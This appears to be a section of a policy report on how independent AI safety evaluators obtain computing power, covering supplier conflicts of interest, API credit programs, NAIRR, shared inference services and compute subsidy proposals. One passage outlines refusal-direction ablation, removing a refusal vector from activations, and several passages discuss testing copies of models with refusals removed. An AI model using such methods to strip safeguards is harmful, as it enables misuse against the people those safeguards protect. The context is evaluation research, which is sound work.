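The framework is easiest to judge in cases where the supplier has a stake in the result. Uhura covers two such cases. Its team tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview with free credits from OpenAI, where several of its co-authors worked. It also tested Anthropic's Claude, so OpenAI supported a comparison between its own models and a rival's.

The third case is a cloud company that has invested in the developer. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* describes a deal in which Microsoft gave OpenAI cheap cloud computing in return for a share of OpenAI's future revenue. Lelapa's Microsoft credits did not create this kind of conflict of interest because Lelapa was testing its own small model. If the same credits had paid for a test of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Microsoft would have had a financial interest in the result.

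The table compares these suppliers with a philanthropic foundation, assuming that the model under test is open-weight and already public.

| Supplier | What it could withdraw | What the evaluator would still have | Result the supplier might prefer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model's developer | Credits, the API account and early access to the next model | The weights, and other companies' APIs | Favorable |
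| A rival developer | Credits and access to its own models, including any used as a judge | The weights and the saved answers | Unfavorable |
| A cloud company that has invested in the developer | Free GPU time and possibly the account | The weights, to run on another cloud at full price | Favorable |
| A foundation | The next grant | The rest of the current grant | Depends on its aims |

Evaluators can easily overlook their dependence on rivals of the developer whose model they are testing. Someone testing a Chinese open-weight model may use OpenAI's models for comparison or scoring, and OpenAI can stop that work by withdrawing access, as it did when it revoked the API key for Agarwal's audit of Kimi K3. The revocation does not show that OpenAI wanted to influence the findings.

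Evaluators of open-weight models who lose a supplier of computing can usually pay for a replacement. Replacing 40 hours of free time on eight H200s would cost about $1,475 at November's median price. A large university lab could pay that, while a volunteer might have to stop. But the developer of a closed model can refuse access no matter how much an evaluator offers to pay. Adan and colleagues' categories don't capture this difference well, because they depend on whether a supplier can withdraw something and ignore how easily the evaluator could replace it.

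A grant offers the most protection while it lasts, since the foundation usually has no product under test and the evaluator can choose where to buy computing. But when Open Philanthropy invited proposals for evaluation work in early 2025, it offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million for only six months to two years. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support "unpredictable and insufficient". Foundations' views about which risks matter can also affect what their grantees study.

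Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies paid more than $10 million into the AI Safety Fund, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The Meridian Institute, an outside body, managed the fund at first. That put some distance between each company and the grantees, although the companies could still decline to give more.

Evaluators who pay all their own costs can still have conflicts of interest. *IBIB* (2026), whose authors all work for Iterate.ai, ranks eleven commercial AI systems, including some from Iterate.ai's competitors. Iterate.ai paid the full $245.99 inference bill, so it didn't depend on donated computing. The company still had a commercial interest in the ranking, which it disclosed, and it withheld one provider's name until it had written permission to publish it.

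Suppliers can also learn what an evaluator is testing. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that without adequate privacy for evaluators, it can be hard to trust their independence or their results. A company that serves a model through an API could read the test questions and train its next model on them. Self-hosting an open-weight model keeps the questions from the developer, though the evaluator still has to trust whoever owns the servers.

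### Influence without censorship

A supplier may be able to affect an evaluator's findings without withdrawing computing access. In *The Steep Cost of Capture*, Whittaker (2021) argues that modern AI depends on data and computing controlled by a few large companies, which gives them influence over the academic institutions that study it. Whittaker compares this with the Cold War, when the US military shaped academic research and punished dissenters.

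Adan and colleagues apply the argument to evaluation. Researchers who need a company's infrastructure have a reason to avoid findings that might lead the company to withdraw access, even if nobody tells them what to write. A group that hopes to renew its credits might study a model's arithmetic mistakes instead of testing whether it will blackmail people. Every result the group published could be accurate, but readers would learn less about the more serious problem. Suppliers can have the same effect by choosing whom to support, without changing anyone's behavior.

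This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly indirect. Whittaker's historical parallel shows that funders have influenced research before, but it doesn't show how much AI companies influence evaluations now. Adan and colleagues coded whether evaluators could act freely and report no case in which a supplier blocked or changed a finding.

Kalkar and colleagues offer a closer parallel with credit rating agencies. Before the 2008 crisis, banks paid these agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another, so the agencies had an incentive to be lenient. The comparison works well when a developer hires its own evaluator. It is weaker for public open-weight models because the developer can't choose who downloads them, so an evaluator it dislikes can still publish results.

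Better evidence would have to separate biased results from avoided topics. Biased results are fairly easy to look for in open-weight models because a group with its own computing can repeat a sample of supported evaluators' tests on the same weights with the same settings. If the supported evaluators consistently reported fewer problems than the repeat tests found, that would suggest influence. Avoided topics are harder to detect. Researchers could compare what groups studied before and after they received computing credits, or compare their original test plans with what they published.

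A study of whether company-supplied computing affects evaluators' findings would need many evaluations. If 65% of unsupported evaluations reported a serious problem and 50% of supported ones did, researchers would need about 170 of each for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. They would also have to account for how companies choose whom to support, since a company may prefer groups that were already sympathetic.

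The dataset from *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) could be a starting point for studying suppliers' influence on evaluators. The paper compares 186 reports that developers issued at release with 248 later sources, mostly from third parties, and finds that third parties covered bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously. This suggests that outsiders add something, but the paper doesn't compare outsiders who depend on a company with those who don't. It also excludes joint evaluations by groups such as METR and Apollo Research because those evaluations covered other risks. A study of supplier influence would need to include these groups because they work closely with developers.

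### Whether disclosure and several suppliers are enough

A common reply is that evaluators can manage the risk by disclosing their support and drawing it from several sources. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting all financial and in-kind support, including API access, and flagging any support from companies whose products are being evaluated. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* adds that no evaluator should rely mainly on one funder and that companies should hold no seats on an evaluator's board.

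Disclosing who supplied the computing is easy and lets readers treat a result with more caution. They can be more confident when a finding goes against the supplier's interest, for example when an evaluator with OpenAI credits reports a serious flaw in an OpenAI model. But disclosure statements appear only in published work, so readers can't learn from them about tests that a group decided not to run.

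Having several suppliers protects an evaluator if any one of them can replace another. If an evaluator has five suppliers, and each independently has an 80% chance of renewing its support, at least one will almost certainly renew, but the chance that all five will is only 33%. An evaluator who needs GPU time from one company, API credits from another and a grant for staff is closer to needing all of them to renew. IrokoBench used five short-term sources and still had no long-term computing arrangement.

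For a one-off test of a public open-weight model, disclosure and a second source of computing are probably enough, especially if the evaluator also publishes the full results. They are less adequate for an organization that has to test every new version for years. Kalkar and colleagues would go further by requiring companies to pay into a fund whose administrator chooses the evaluators.

Even that fund wouldn't remove every tie. Kalkar and colleagues also cite work on the close social and professional links between evaluators and staff at leading AI companies, who often share the same ideas about risk. Evaluators with their own GPUs could still overlook a problem because everyone they know considers it unimportant.

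### Staying on the developers' good side

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 on evaluators who test closed models before release. Some said they now had days instead of weeks to run their tests. Researchers often shared a single API connection with other testers and quickly reached its usage limits, while larger tests were using more and more computing.

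Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access to their private models voluntarily, and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side." He attributed short testing periods, limited API access and expensive benchmarks to this dependence. His account is direct testimony that evaluators feel the kind of pressure Whittaker describes, though he did not say that anyone had softened a finding because of it.

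Closer cooperation with developers may give evaluators better access without making them less dependent. Kalkar and colleagues write that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in September 2026 to place independent evaluators inside their companies with privileges like those of employees, and that disputes over publishing findings have already begun. From 2028, Illinois will require annual audits of large frontier developers by "financially independent" auditors. It isn't clear whether accepting free computing credits would disqualify an auditor.

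Before release, developers of open-weight models have the same power. They decide who may test the model, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, and how long the testing may last. Once the weights are public, evaluators can get them without the developer's goodwill.

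## Credits, research accounts and shared services

An evaluator who lacks the hardware to run a model's weights can look for free or subsidized computing from developers, cloud companies, governments and foundations. Much of this help can't be used to run a downloaded model.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic give researchers

OpenAI and Anthropic each run a program that gives outside researchers free use of their APIs. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* and Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* set out the terms.

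| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who may apply | Researchers at universities and other research organizations, and nonprofits that do research | Researchers working on safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers a high priority |
| Amount | Up to $1,000 | $1,000, rarely more |
| Reviews | March, June, September and December | First Monday of each month |
| Reply | Credits 4–6 weeks after the review | Prompt notice if successful, otherwise none |
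| Duration | 12 months, with no extension | No expiry date listed |
| Models | Publicly available ones | Standard public ones, without fine-tuning |
| Publication | Under OpenAI's sharing and publication policy | No conditions listed |

Someone who applies to OpenAI just after the March review waits until June and then another four to six weeks, more than four months in all. That is longer than the 59 days between Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 and its announcement of GLM-5.3. Anthropic decides faster, but it sometimes gets thousands of applications in a week and doesn't explain rejections. OpenAI and Anthropic both let past applicants apply again.

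OpenAI's program may no longer be open. *OpenAI for Startups*, a directory entry checked in September 2026, lists it as discontinued, although OpenAI still has an application page. The company's page is better evidence than a third-party directory, but an evaluator should check that the form works before relying on the money.

At Lee and Brumley's prices, $1,000 buys 19 attempts at an ExploitBench bug with GPT-5.5 in their plain harness, or about 100 through Codex. Artificial Analysis' tasks cost less, averaging $2.34 each with Claude Opus 5 and $0.68 with GLM-5.3, both at maximum reasoning, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At those prices, $1,000 in credits would cover about 430 tasks with Opus 5. The same amount in cash would cover about 1,470 with GLM-5.3, but OpenAI and Anthropic credits can't be spent on Z.ai's API or a rented server.

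OpenAI also has a much larger program that offers academics free ChatGPT access. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reports that it runs through 2027 and lets each researcher invite four collaborators. According to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, it is for scientists, mathematicians and engineers at selected institutions. An evaluator at one of these institutions could use ChatGPT to write a harness or read logs, but would still need GPUs to run an open-weight model.

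### Red-teaming under the ordinary rules

Safety tests often involve requests that a company's usage policy forbids, and neither program exempts its researchers from that policy. Anthropic acts when an organization's prompts break the rules too often. It makes exceptions for people who already collaborate closely with one of its employees, if the employee starts an internal approval process. It refers jailbreak researchers to a separate bug bounty. An evaluator who has no such collaborator at the company therefore has a harder time getting permission for adversarial work.

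Anthropic also recommends that a research program with many members use a single account and share the credits. This is convenient, but Anthropic's enforcement applies to the whole organization, so one member's jailbreak tests could interrupt everyone else's work. OpenAI tells suspended researchers to appeal through its help center.

Adan and colleagues count the ability to run adversarial tests without risking loss of access as part of an evaluator's independence. Neither program offers this protection for the company's own models. Evaluators who host an open-weight model themselves don't risk losing access to it, but they could still lose access to the judge model if a company hosts it.

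### Credits for the judge

People who test downloaded weights can still spend these credits on a closed model to score the answers. Developers also use closed models as judges. Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna as the judge for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, so anyone who wants to reproduce that score needs an OpenAI account as well as the weights.

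Judging the 313 StrongREJECT answers once costs about $1.50 at GLM-5.2's prices. Even with a judge ten times as expensive, a small award of $1,000 would pay for about 66 passes, or more than 20,000 verdicts. Scoring long agent work costs more. The judge bill for one PaperBench evaluation is $1,320, which would exceed the whole award.

A safety judge reads harmful requests and sometimes harmful answers. If the company's filters count those as violations, an account used only for judging could have a very high violation rate even though its owner asked for nothing dangerous. OpenAI revoked Agarwal's key after work that included both this kind of judging and direct biology questions.

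A closed model used as a judge may also be withdrawn. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that companies retire old models and that nobody can then replicate research that used them. Two versions of GPT-3.5 that researchers compared in 2023 are already unavailable. An evaluator should save every answer and verdict, and score a sample with an open-weight judge that others can download.

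Michaelov and colleagues' main argument is also a reason why API credits are a poor substitute for compute. Researchers can use a closed service to prove that a behavior exists, because one example is enough. They can't use it to study a model's internal mechanisms, and they can use it for ordinary evaluation only "in principle", because the version isn't fixed. Open weights remove most of these limits, but only for people with the resources to run the models.

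### Cloud credits and what they buy

Cloud credits are closer to what a self-hoster needs because they can pay for GPUs, but their value depends on the supplier's prices. $10,000 of credits rents eight H200s for 158 hours from Amazon or 118 hours from Microsoft at the rates VPSBenchmarks listed. $10,000 in cash rents them for 271 hours at Sarı's November median. The Microsoft credits are worth about $4,350 to an evaluator who could have rented at that median price. GPU quotas may also stop a new customer from spending the credits quickly.

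Some inference providers also give credits, which can pay for API access to open-weight models. *OpenAI for Startups* lists up to $50,000 from Together AI, with a review of 5 to 14 days, and up to $25,000 from Baseten plus $2,500 for its model APIs. At the earlier estimate of $5.20 per attempt for GLM-5.2, $50,000 would cover about 9,600 agent attempts. The $50,000 is 50 times the typical researcher award and arrives sooner. Because these programs are for startups, a small evaluation company might qualify, but a university lab or a volunteer probably wouldn't.

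GLM-5.3's license could limit where people spend such credits. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, anyone can run and fine-tune the model, but a company that sells access to inference or fine-tuning must pass a Z.ai security review before commercial use if its group takes in more than $10 billion in any twelve months. This condition covers the largest clouds, so an evaluator with credits there may not find GLM-5.3 among the hosted models. It doesn't seem to apply to renting a bare server and loading the weights onto it.

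### GPU time on public machines

In the US, the main public route is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers free computing from government and company suppliers. It began as a pilot, and in September 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $35 million over five years for a center to run it. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) will lead the new center with a partner in Texas. NSF says the center will operate the portal, coordinate suppliers and train users. Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* slightly overstates this, since the award has an end date.

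An application works as follows.

1. The researcher submits a proposal of up to three pages, at any time of year.
2. At least two reviewers assess it, in rounds that take place about once a month.
3. A committee with a representative from every supplier matches successful projects to machines, and may change the amount or the type of resource.
4. The researcher hears within three months, according to NAIRR Pilot (2025). Granted AI gives a tighter schedule, with decisions by the end of the month after a deadline on the 15th.

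Full NAIRR Pilot projects last about a year. Start-up projects last up to three months and take about two weeks to review, according to *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* (2026), a guide from UCR Research Computing at the University of California, Riverside. They are meant for benchmarking, testing code and preparing a full proposal, so a short evaluation of a new model seems to fit.

The difference in waiting time can determine whether evaluators get compute before a newer model is released. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. A full proposal submitted that day would have missed the June deadline, gone into the July round and received a decision by 31 August, after the GLM-5.3 weights were public. A start-up request could have succeeded by early July. Evaluators who want a full project should propose to test a class of large models and choose the model later.

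NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* set no upper limit on requests in 2024, but applicants still have to justify the amount. Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* points them to example estimates. For the 41-task agent test with GLM-5.2, an estimate might look like this:

```
one run:  12.3 million output tokens ÷ 600 per second ≈ 5.7 hours
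8 runs × 2 versions of the model ≈ 91 server-hours
91 × 8 GPUs ≈ 730 GPU-hours
+ 50% for setup and idle time ≈ 1,100 GPU-hours
```

The two versions are the original and a copy with its refusals removed. The speed is an assumption, and training the second version would take more time. Renting 1,100 GPU-hours would cost about $5,000 at the median H200 price. That much compute is a small request for a system that, according to UCR Research Computing, suits training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.

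NAIRR publishes each award with the researcher's name, the project's title and abstract, and the resources. This is reasonable for public money, but it lets developers see which tests to expect. The matching committee raises a more sensitive issue because NAIRR also distributes API credits for OpenAI and Anthropic models, so company representatives may see a proposal to test their products or a competitor's. Applicants who ask only for government-funded resources can request that non-government partners not see their proposals. This option is often available to evaluators who need GPUs for an open-weight model, but not if they also want credits to use a closed model as a judge.

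Outside the US, the UK's AI Research Resource and Europe's EuroHPC program allocate time on national and regional supercomputers. Eligibility depends largely on location, as it does for NAIRR. OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict credits to countries where they offer their services. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has adequate computing power.

Nodes on these machines have fewer GPUs than a rented server with eight large ones, so a grant of GPU-hours isn't equivalent to renting such a server. Isambard-AI, the largest UK machine, has four GPUs of 96 GB per node. Two nodes have 768 GB, barely more than the 753 GB that GLM-5.2's 8-bit weights take, so an evaluator would need three to leave room for conversations. Leonardo, a EuroHPC machine in Italy, has four GPUs of 64 GB per node, so even three nodes would leave too little room. Its GPUs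 are A100s, which also lack hardware support for the 8-bit number format that Z.ai uses.

Supercomputers usually run batch jobs. A user submits a program, waits in a queue and gets the machine for a fixed time, often a day or less. This works well for fixed-question tests, but agent tests are harder to run because many need internet access and containers (sealed software environments), which some public machines restrict. Z.ai allowed GLM-5.3 ten hours and 600 turns per attempt on Terminal-Bench 3.0, with each attempt in its own container. A batch job's time limit could cut off the slowest attempts and make the model look less capable.

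Many public calls are also for using AI in science rather than testing AI. NERSC, the US Department of Energy's main scientific computing center, asked applicants to its 2026 AI call to describe the impact on the scientific community. The call also offered up to 20,000 node-hours on processors without GPUs for making datasets, which would be little help to someone trying to run GLM-5.3. NERSC's allocation year ends on 19 January 2027.

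### Grants that cover everything

Foundation grants avoid most of these restrictions because evaluators can spend the money on GPUs, APIs, a judge and staff. Open Philanthropy's call for evaluation work was open to anyone, including companies and people who wanted to start an organization, though for-profit applicants faced a higher bar. The foundation aimed to reply to short initial applications within two weeks, faster than most of the credit programs.

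A $200,000 grant, the smallest in the call's range, would rent eight H200s for about 1,360 hours at the November median price if a quarter of it were set aside for computing. That would be plenty for GLM-5.2. The call closed in April 2025, so evaluators can no longer apply, but it shows what a grant can offer. It mostly sought new benchmarks and research on evaluation methods, so a group that wanted to run existing tests on every new open-weight model would have had a weaker case, even though that work needs steady funding.

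### One shared copy of a model

Researchers who need to study a large model's internals but don't need a private copy can use the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Northeastern University leads with National Science Foundation funding. NDIF runs models on its own GPUs and lets outside researchers read and change the models' internal values remotely. Researchers write their experiments with NNsight, an open-source Python library.

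1. NDIF loads a model onto its GPUs and keeps it there for many users.
2. A researcher writes a short program on an ordinary computer, specifying a prompt and the layers to read or alter.
3. NNsight sends these instructions to NDIF.
4. NDIF runs the prompt through the model, and at each chosen layer it records the activations or replaces them with the researcher's values.
5. The researcher gets back the model's output and any values the program saved.

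This shares the cost of hardware in the same way as an ordinary API, but with much deeper access. For example, a researcher can look for the internal pattern that produces refusals by averaging a layer's activations over harmful requests and subtracting the average over harmless ones. The result is a direction, r, which the researcher scales to length one. The program then removes it from each activation, h, while the model answers:

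```
h_new = h − (h · r) × r
```

If the model stops refusing, the researcher has seen roughly what an attacker could achieve by removing the pattern from the weights. The shared copy doesn't change, because the edit applies only to that experiment. This method can partly replace the modified-model tests that ordinary APIs don't allow.

NDIF has hosted Meta's Llama 3.1 models up to the 405-billion-parameter version, which is too large for most university labs to run. The European Deep Inference Fabric (eDIF), at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany, uses the same NNsight interface on its own GPUs. In a 2025 pilot, 16 researchers used it with models including GPT-2 and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, both much smaller than GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. The lists of hosted models change, and evaluators who need a particular new model depend on the operator to load it.

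The eDIF pilot users had trouble with slow downloads and interrupted runs. The downloads were slow because of the amount of data involved. Each of the 126 layers in Llama 3.1 405B outputs 16,384 values per token, so saving every layer's output takes about 4 MB per token at two bytes per value, or 4 GB for a 1,000-token prompt. Researchers can avoid most of this data transfer by calculating averages on the server and downloading only the result.

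Shared services are also a poor fit for full fine-tuning, since permanent changes to the weights would affect everyone else's experiments. Long agent tests would occupy the model for hours, leaving less capacity for other users. An evaluator could use NDIF to study why a model refuses requests and then rent a server to measure how a fine-tuned copy behaves over hundreds of turns.

### GLM-5.3's two weeks with selected partners

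All these routes depend on the model already being public. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks because the model had become unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai measured its ExploitBench score at 54.4%, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that only selected security partners got access, in controlled environments. An AI governance researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds.

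Security companies gained the most, because they could study the model before attackers had the weights. Open-source maintainers could also apply to have a GLM model scan their code, and Z.ai published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities that its models had found in 269 projects. Fixing those flaws has more lasting value than new refusal training, since Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified the model after release.

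The program left out most independent evaluators. Hugging Face's *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program* reproduces Z.ai's application form, which invites organizations in AI, cybersecurity, research and technology. A university group could apply under that wording, but an individual such as Agarwal apparently couldn't. The program's focus on security also left no obvious place for people who study honesty, bias or biological risks.

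During the two weeks, outsiders could still pay to use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's API, at the same token prices as GLM-5.2. They could measure how often the served model refused, subject to the usual uncertainty about filters, but they couldn't train the refusals away. Z.ai could have offered a version with the refusals already removed, as the developers of Apertus 1.5 did, through a restricted API that kept the weights on its servers.

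Two weeks was also a short time for a full assessment. Even with its own servers and staff, CAISI (2026) took until 22 days after release to finish its work on GLM-5.2. A longer delay would have given partners more time but kept the model from everyone else for longer, including defenders who weren't on the list.

Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, calls the hardware requirement brutal, and puts the minimum at 217 GB. At about 2.3 bits per parameter, that must be for a heavily compressed copy. Three H100s could hold it for about $12 an hour, but compression may have altered its behavior, as with the 2.5-bit Kimi K3. The 8-bit version needs as much memory as GLM-5.2's because Z.ai kept the same base model and changed only the later training. Outsiders could therefore have spent the preceding two weeks debugging their harness on GLM-5.2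 and reserving a server, then started testing on the day the weights came out.

Z.ai handled a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, differently. It first appeared on OpenRouter and other platforms as Ox Alpha, with no developer named, and many people used it before Z.ai confirmed its identity and released the weights. Anyone could test it early without joining a partnership, but they couldn't tell whose model they were testing or whether the public weights would match it.

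## Proposals to subsidize compute and the case against them

Several proposals would give researchers larger or more permanent public support than the credits and allocations they use now. Hardly any mention people who test AI models.

### A permanent NAIRR

NAIRR, the US program that gives researchers free computing, has no law of its own to guarantee its future. The U.S. Senate's *Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence Act* (CREATE AI Act, 2026) would provide one. The bill gives NAIRR two purposes, advancing AI research and developing AI skills in the workforce.

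Under the bill, US-based researchers at universities and nonprofits could use the subsidized compute, so a group such as METR would probably qualify. A small evaluation company would qualify only if it had received federal funding or if two senior science officials made an exception. A person with no affiliation would not qualify. The bill requires a free tier, but the size of that tier would depend on "available funds", and the bill doesn't authorize any.

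*Heinrich, Young, Rounds, Booker Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation*, from the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the bill's sponsors, lists four goals for the bill, including support for testing and evaluating AI systems "developed and deployed in the United States". The Senate text contains no such goal. Even if it did, the wording would not make clear whether testing a Chinese model such as GLM-5.3 counts.

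*Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2026) leaves testing out of its own list of goals. It quotes Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, who supports the bill partly because he believes scientists need to be able to evaluate models independently. The bill would allow NSF to help evaluators but wouldn't require it to.

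The House version has made more progress. LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) records that the House Science Committee approved an amended version 29–0 on 25 June 2026, and listed no further action as of early September. If the bill doesn't become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. According to MeriTalk's *House Members Take Another Swing at CREATE AI Act*, the 2025 House text relied on donations from agencies and companies instead of new federal money.

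NSF has gone ahead without the law with a new operations center, which *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) describes as a step from pilot to permanent resource. The pilot connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources in its first two and a half years. The center's award averages $7 million a year, and suppliers still have to contribute the GPUs.

### CalCompute and the AI Action Plan

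California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, provides for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Under the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a 14-member consortium is to design a cloud platform that is "fully owned and hosted" and has staff to run it and help users. The consortium must also recommend, in a report, how to choose users and projects. The statute doesn't mention evaluators, though advancing safe AI is a stated purpose of CalCompute.

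None of this takes effect until the legislature provides money, which it had not done as of spring 2026, according to the UC CalCompute Coalition's *Primary Documents* page. The coalition's *What the Consortium Does* explains that the consortium cannot form without that money. The consortium's report is due on 1 January 2027, and in August the State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code* showed no filing.

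A private nonprofit, also called CalCompute, has been raising money to write its own report. It asked for $3,700 for language models and $10,000 for computing, and it plans to do work that includes benchmarking and testing how well open-weight models resist misuse. That work is closer to what independent evaluators need than anything in the statute, but $10,000 would rent eight H200s for only about 11 days at Sarı's November median price.

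The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instead calls for spot and forward markets for compute, like those for other commodities. It says academics and startups often can't afford the long contracts that cloud companies want. Platts' new daily GPU prices could help such a market develop.

In a forward market, an evaluator could fix the price of a future rental. Renting eight B300s from Nebius for 100 hours would have cost $4,880 at the May price of $6.10 per GPU-hour and $7,600 at the October price of $9.50. A forward contract at the May price would have saved $2,720, but the evaluator would have lost money if prices had fallen. A forward contract also doesn't help a group that can't afford either price.

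| Proposal | Status in late 2026 | Beneficiaries it names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CREATE AI Act | House committee approved its version in June; Senate version went to committee in April | Researchers, educators and students |
| NAIRR operations center | Funded for five years | Researchers, educators and students |
| CalCompute | Law, but inactive without funding | Left to the consortium |
| AI Action Plan's compute markets | Federal policy, with private price indices appearing | Academics and startups |

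None of the four reserves compute for safety evaluation. The UK came closer in 2023, when it promised priority use of its public AI supercomputers to the government team that later became AISI. That helped a state institute but gave independent groups no share.

### The argument for a subsidy

Supporters of the CREATE AI Act mostly argue that only a few companies can afford serious AI research. MacKenzie, in *CREATE AI Act Passes House Committee*, makes this case for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that endorsed the bill. The narrower argument for subsidizing evaluators has four premises:

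1. There is too little outside testing of open-weight models.
2. The cost of computing is a main reason.
3. Subsidized computing would lead to more testing.
4. Evaluators can accept the subsidy and remain independent.

The premises could all be true of one kind of test and not another, so a general argument for public compute doesn't settle whether to subsidize a particular kind.

### Is there too little outside testing?

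Evaluators pay for a test, but everyone who uses the model benefits from it, so some shortage of testing is likely. RAND's review, in which most of 37 model families met none of the criteria, also suggests a shortage.

Outside groups do test the best-known models. CAISI, SaferAI and Irregular tested GLM-5.2, and Agarwal and two state institutes tested Kimi K3. The shortage of outside testing seems to be worst for less prominent models and for expensive tests, such as repeated agent runs and tests of modified copies. Paying several more groups to run the same public benchmark on GLM-5.3 would do little to reduce that shortage.

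### Is computing what holds evaluators back?

Cost is clearly a barrier to running some tests. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* estimates that comparing six agents on PaperBench, with three runs each, would cost more than $150,000. Very few university groups could pay that for one study.

Kenya's AI Safety Institute is another example. According to Adan and colleagues, it has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate but no documented computing resources of its own. More GPU time could help it substantially, provided it also controlled what it tested.

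The fetal ultrasound study needed only one consumer-grade GPU, yet African institutions did none of the design or analysis. Adan and colleagues conclude that hardware wasn't the barrier and point instead to expertise, institutional capacity and authority over the evaluation. Free supercomputer time would not have changed any of these. The study concerned medical imaging rather than language-model safety, but the same barriers could affect a hospital or university asked to contribute data to a safety test.

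Staff are often more expensive than GPUs. An engineer who costs $200,000 a year, including benefits and overhead, costs about $15,400 for four weeks. The same amount would rent an H200 server at the median price for about 417 hours. The 1,100 GPU-hours estimated earlier for a thorough agent test of two versions of GLM-5.2 would cost about $5,000.

Universities may also struggle to hire skilled people at any salary they can pay. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites research showing that about 70% of new AI PhDs went to industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Slides from the National Research Platform, a shared academic computing network, estimate that fewer than 6% of US colleges can afford the staff to operate AI hardware, so a college given a free server could have nobody to run it.

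The most relevant survey is *The Main Resource is the Human* (2023), for which Georgetown's CSET questioned more than 400 AI researchers. Respondents cited a shortage of skilled people more often than a shortage of compute. But the survey covered AI research in general and was done before lengthy agent tests became common, so it is only weak evidence about evaluators in 2026.

Engineering problems can waste whatever computing a group has. On two of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's benchmarks, errors in the test environment occurred in about 40% of runs. In the original version of tau-bench, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. In both cases, more GPUs would only have produced more misleading results.

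**Private test material** takes specialists' time to write. In its 2025 call for evaluation work, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) named three problems: tests that are too easy, an immature science of evaluation, and outsiders' limited access to models. It wanted tasks that would take leading experts days to finish, with some kept private. It did not list a shortage of compute among the three problems, though grantees could spend the money on compute.

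Evaluators also need specialists to interpret results. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) compares two reports on AI and biological weapons, from RAND and the US National Academies. Both concluded that building such a weapon still took substantial expertise, but RAND examined general-purpose models and considered the risk much more urgent. An evaluator who runs a biology test without an expert may not know what a high score means.

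Time matters because models are replaced quickly. Even though CAISI has its own servers, its assessment of GLM-5.2 took more than a third of the time between that model's release and the announcement of GLM-5.3. CAISI also did not test the model with its refusals removed, and a lack of GPUs was probably not the reason.

Legal risk can also discourage testing. Adan and colleagues cite researchers who want a legal "safe harbour" for evaluators, because people who probe models may lose access or face legal threats. This is mostly a problem with closed models, but evaluators of open-weight models must still follow the terms of any cloud service or judge model they use.

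Compute is therefore a main barrier for groups that already have engineers and a good test, especially if they want to modify a very large model or repeat a long agent task. Groups with neither engineers nor a good test don't yet face the compute costs that a subsidy would help with.

### Would a subsidy produce more tests?

NAIRR is the obvious place to look for evidence, but Bruch's figure of 900 teams and educators doesn't show how many evaluated a model. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) says the bill would let more researchers "develop and test advanced AI systems", which covers far more than safety work. Evaluators would have to compete for computing time with people studying proteins or training new models. Reserving a share for evaluation would avoid that competition but could leave machines unused when evaluators aren't ready.

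Evaluators need compute in short bursts, while allocations often last a year, so a server reserved for them could be idle most of the time. A subsidy program could lend it to others when it is idle, but would need a way to reclaim it when a new model comes out.

A subsidy paid in dollars buys less compute as prices rise. At Nebius's on-demand price in early May 2026, $1 million would have rented eight H100s for about 42,400 hours. By October, it would have rented them for only 27,800. During a shortage, an evaluator with a grant may also find nothing to rent. A program that promises hours on machines it already controls protects evaluators from both problems but bears the risk that the hardware becomes outdated.

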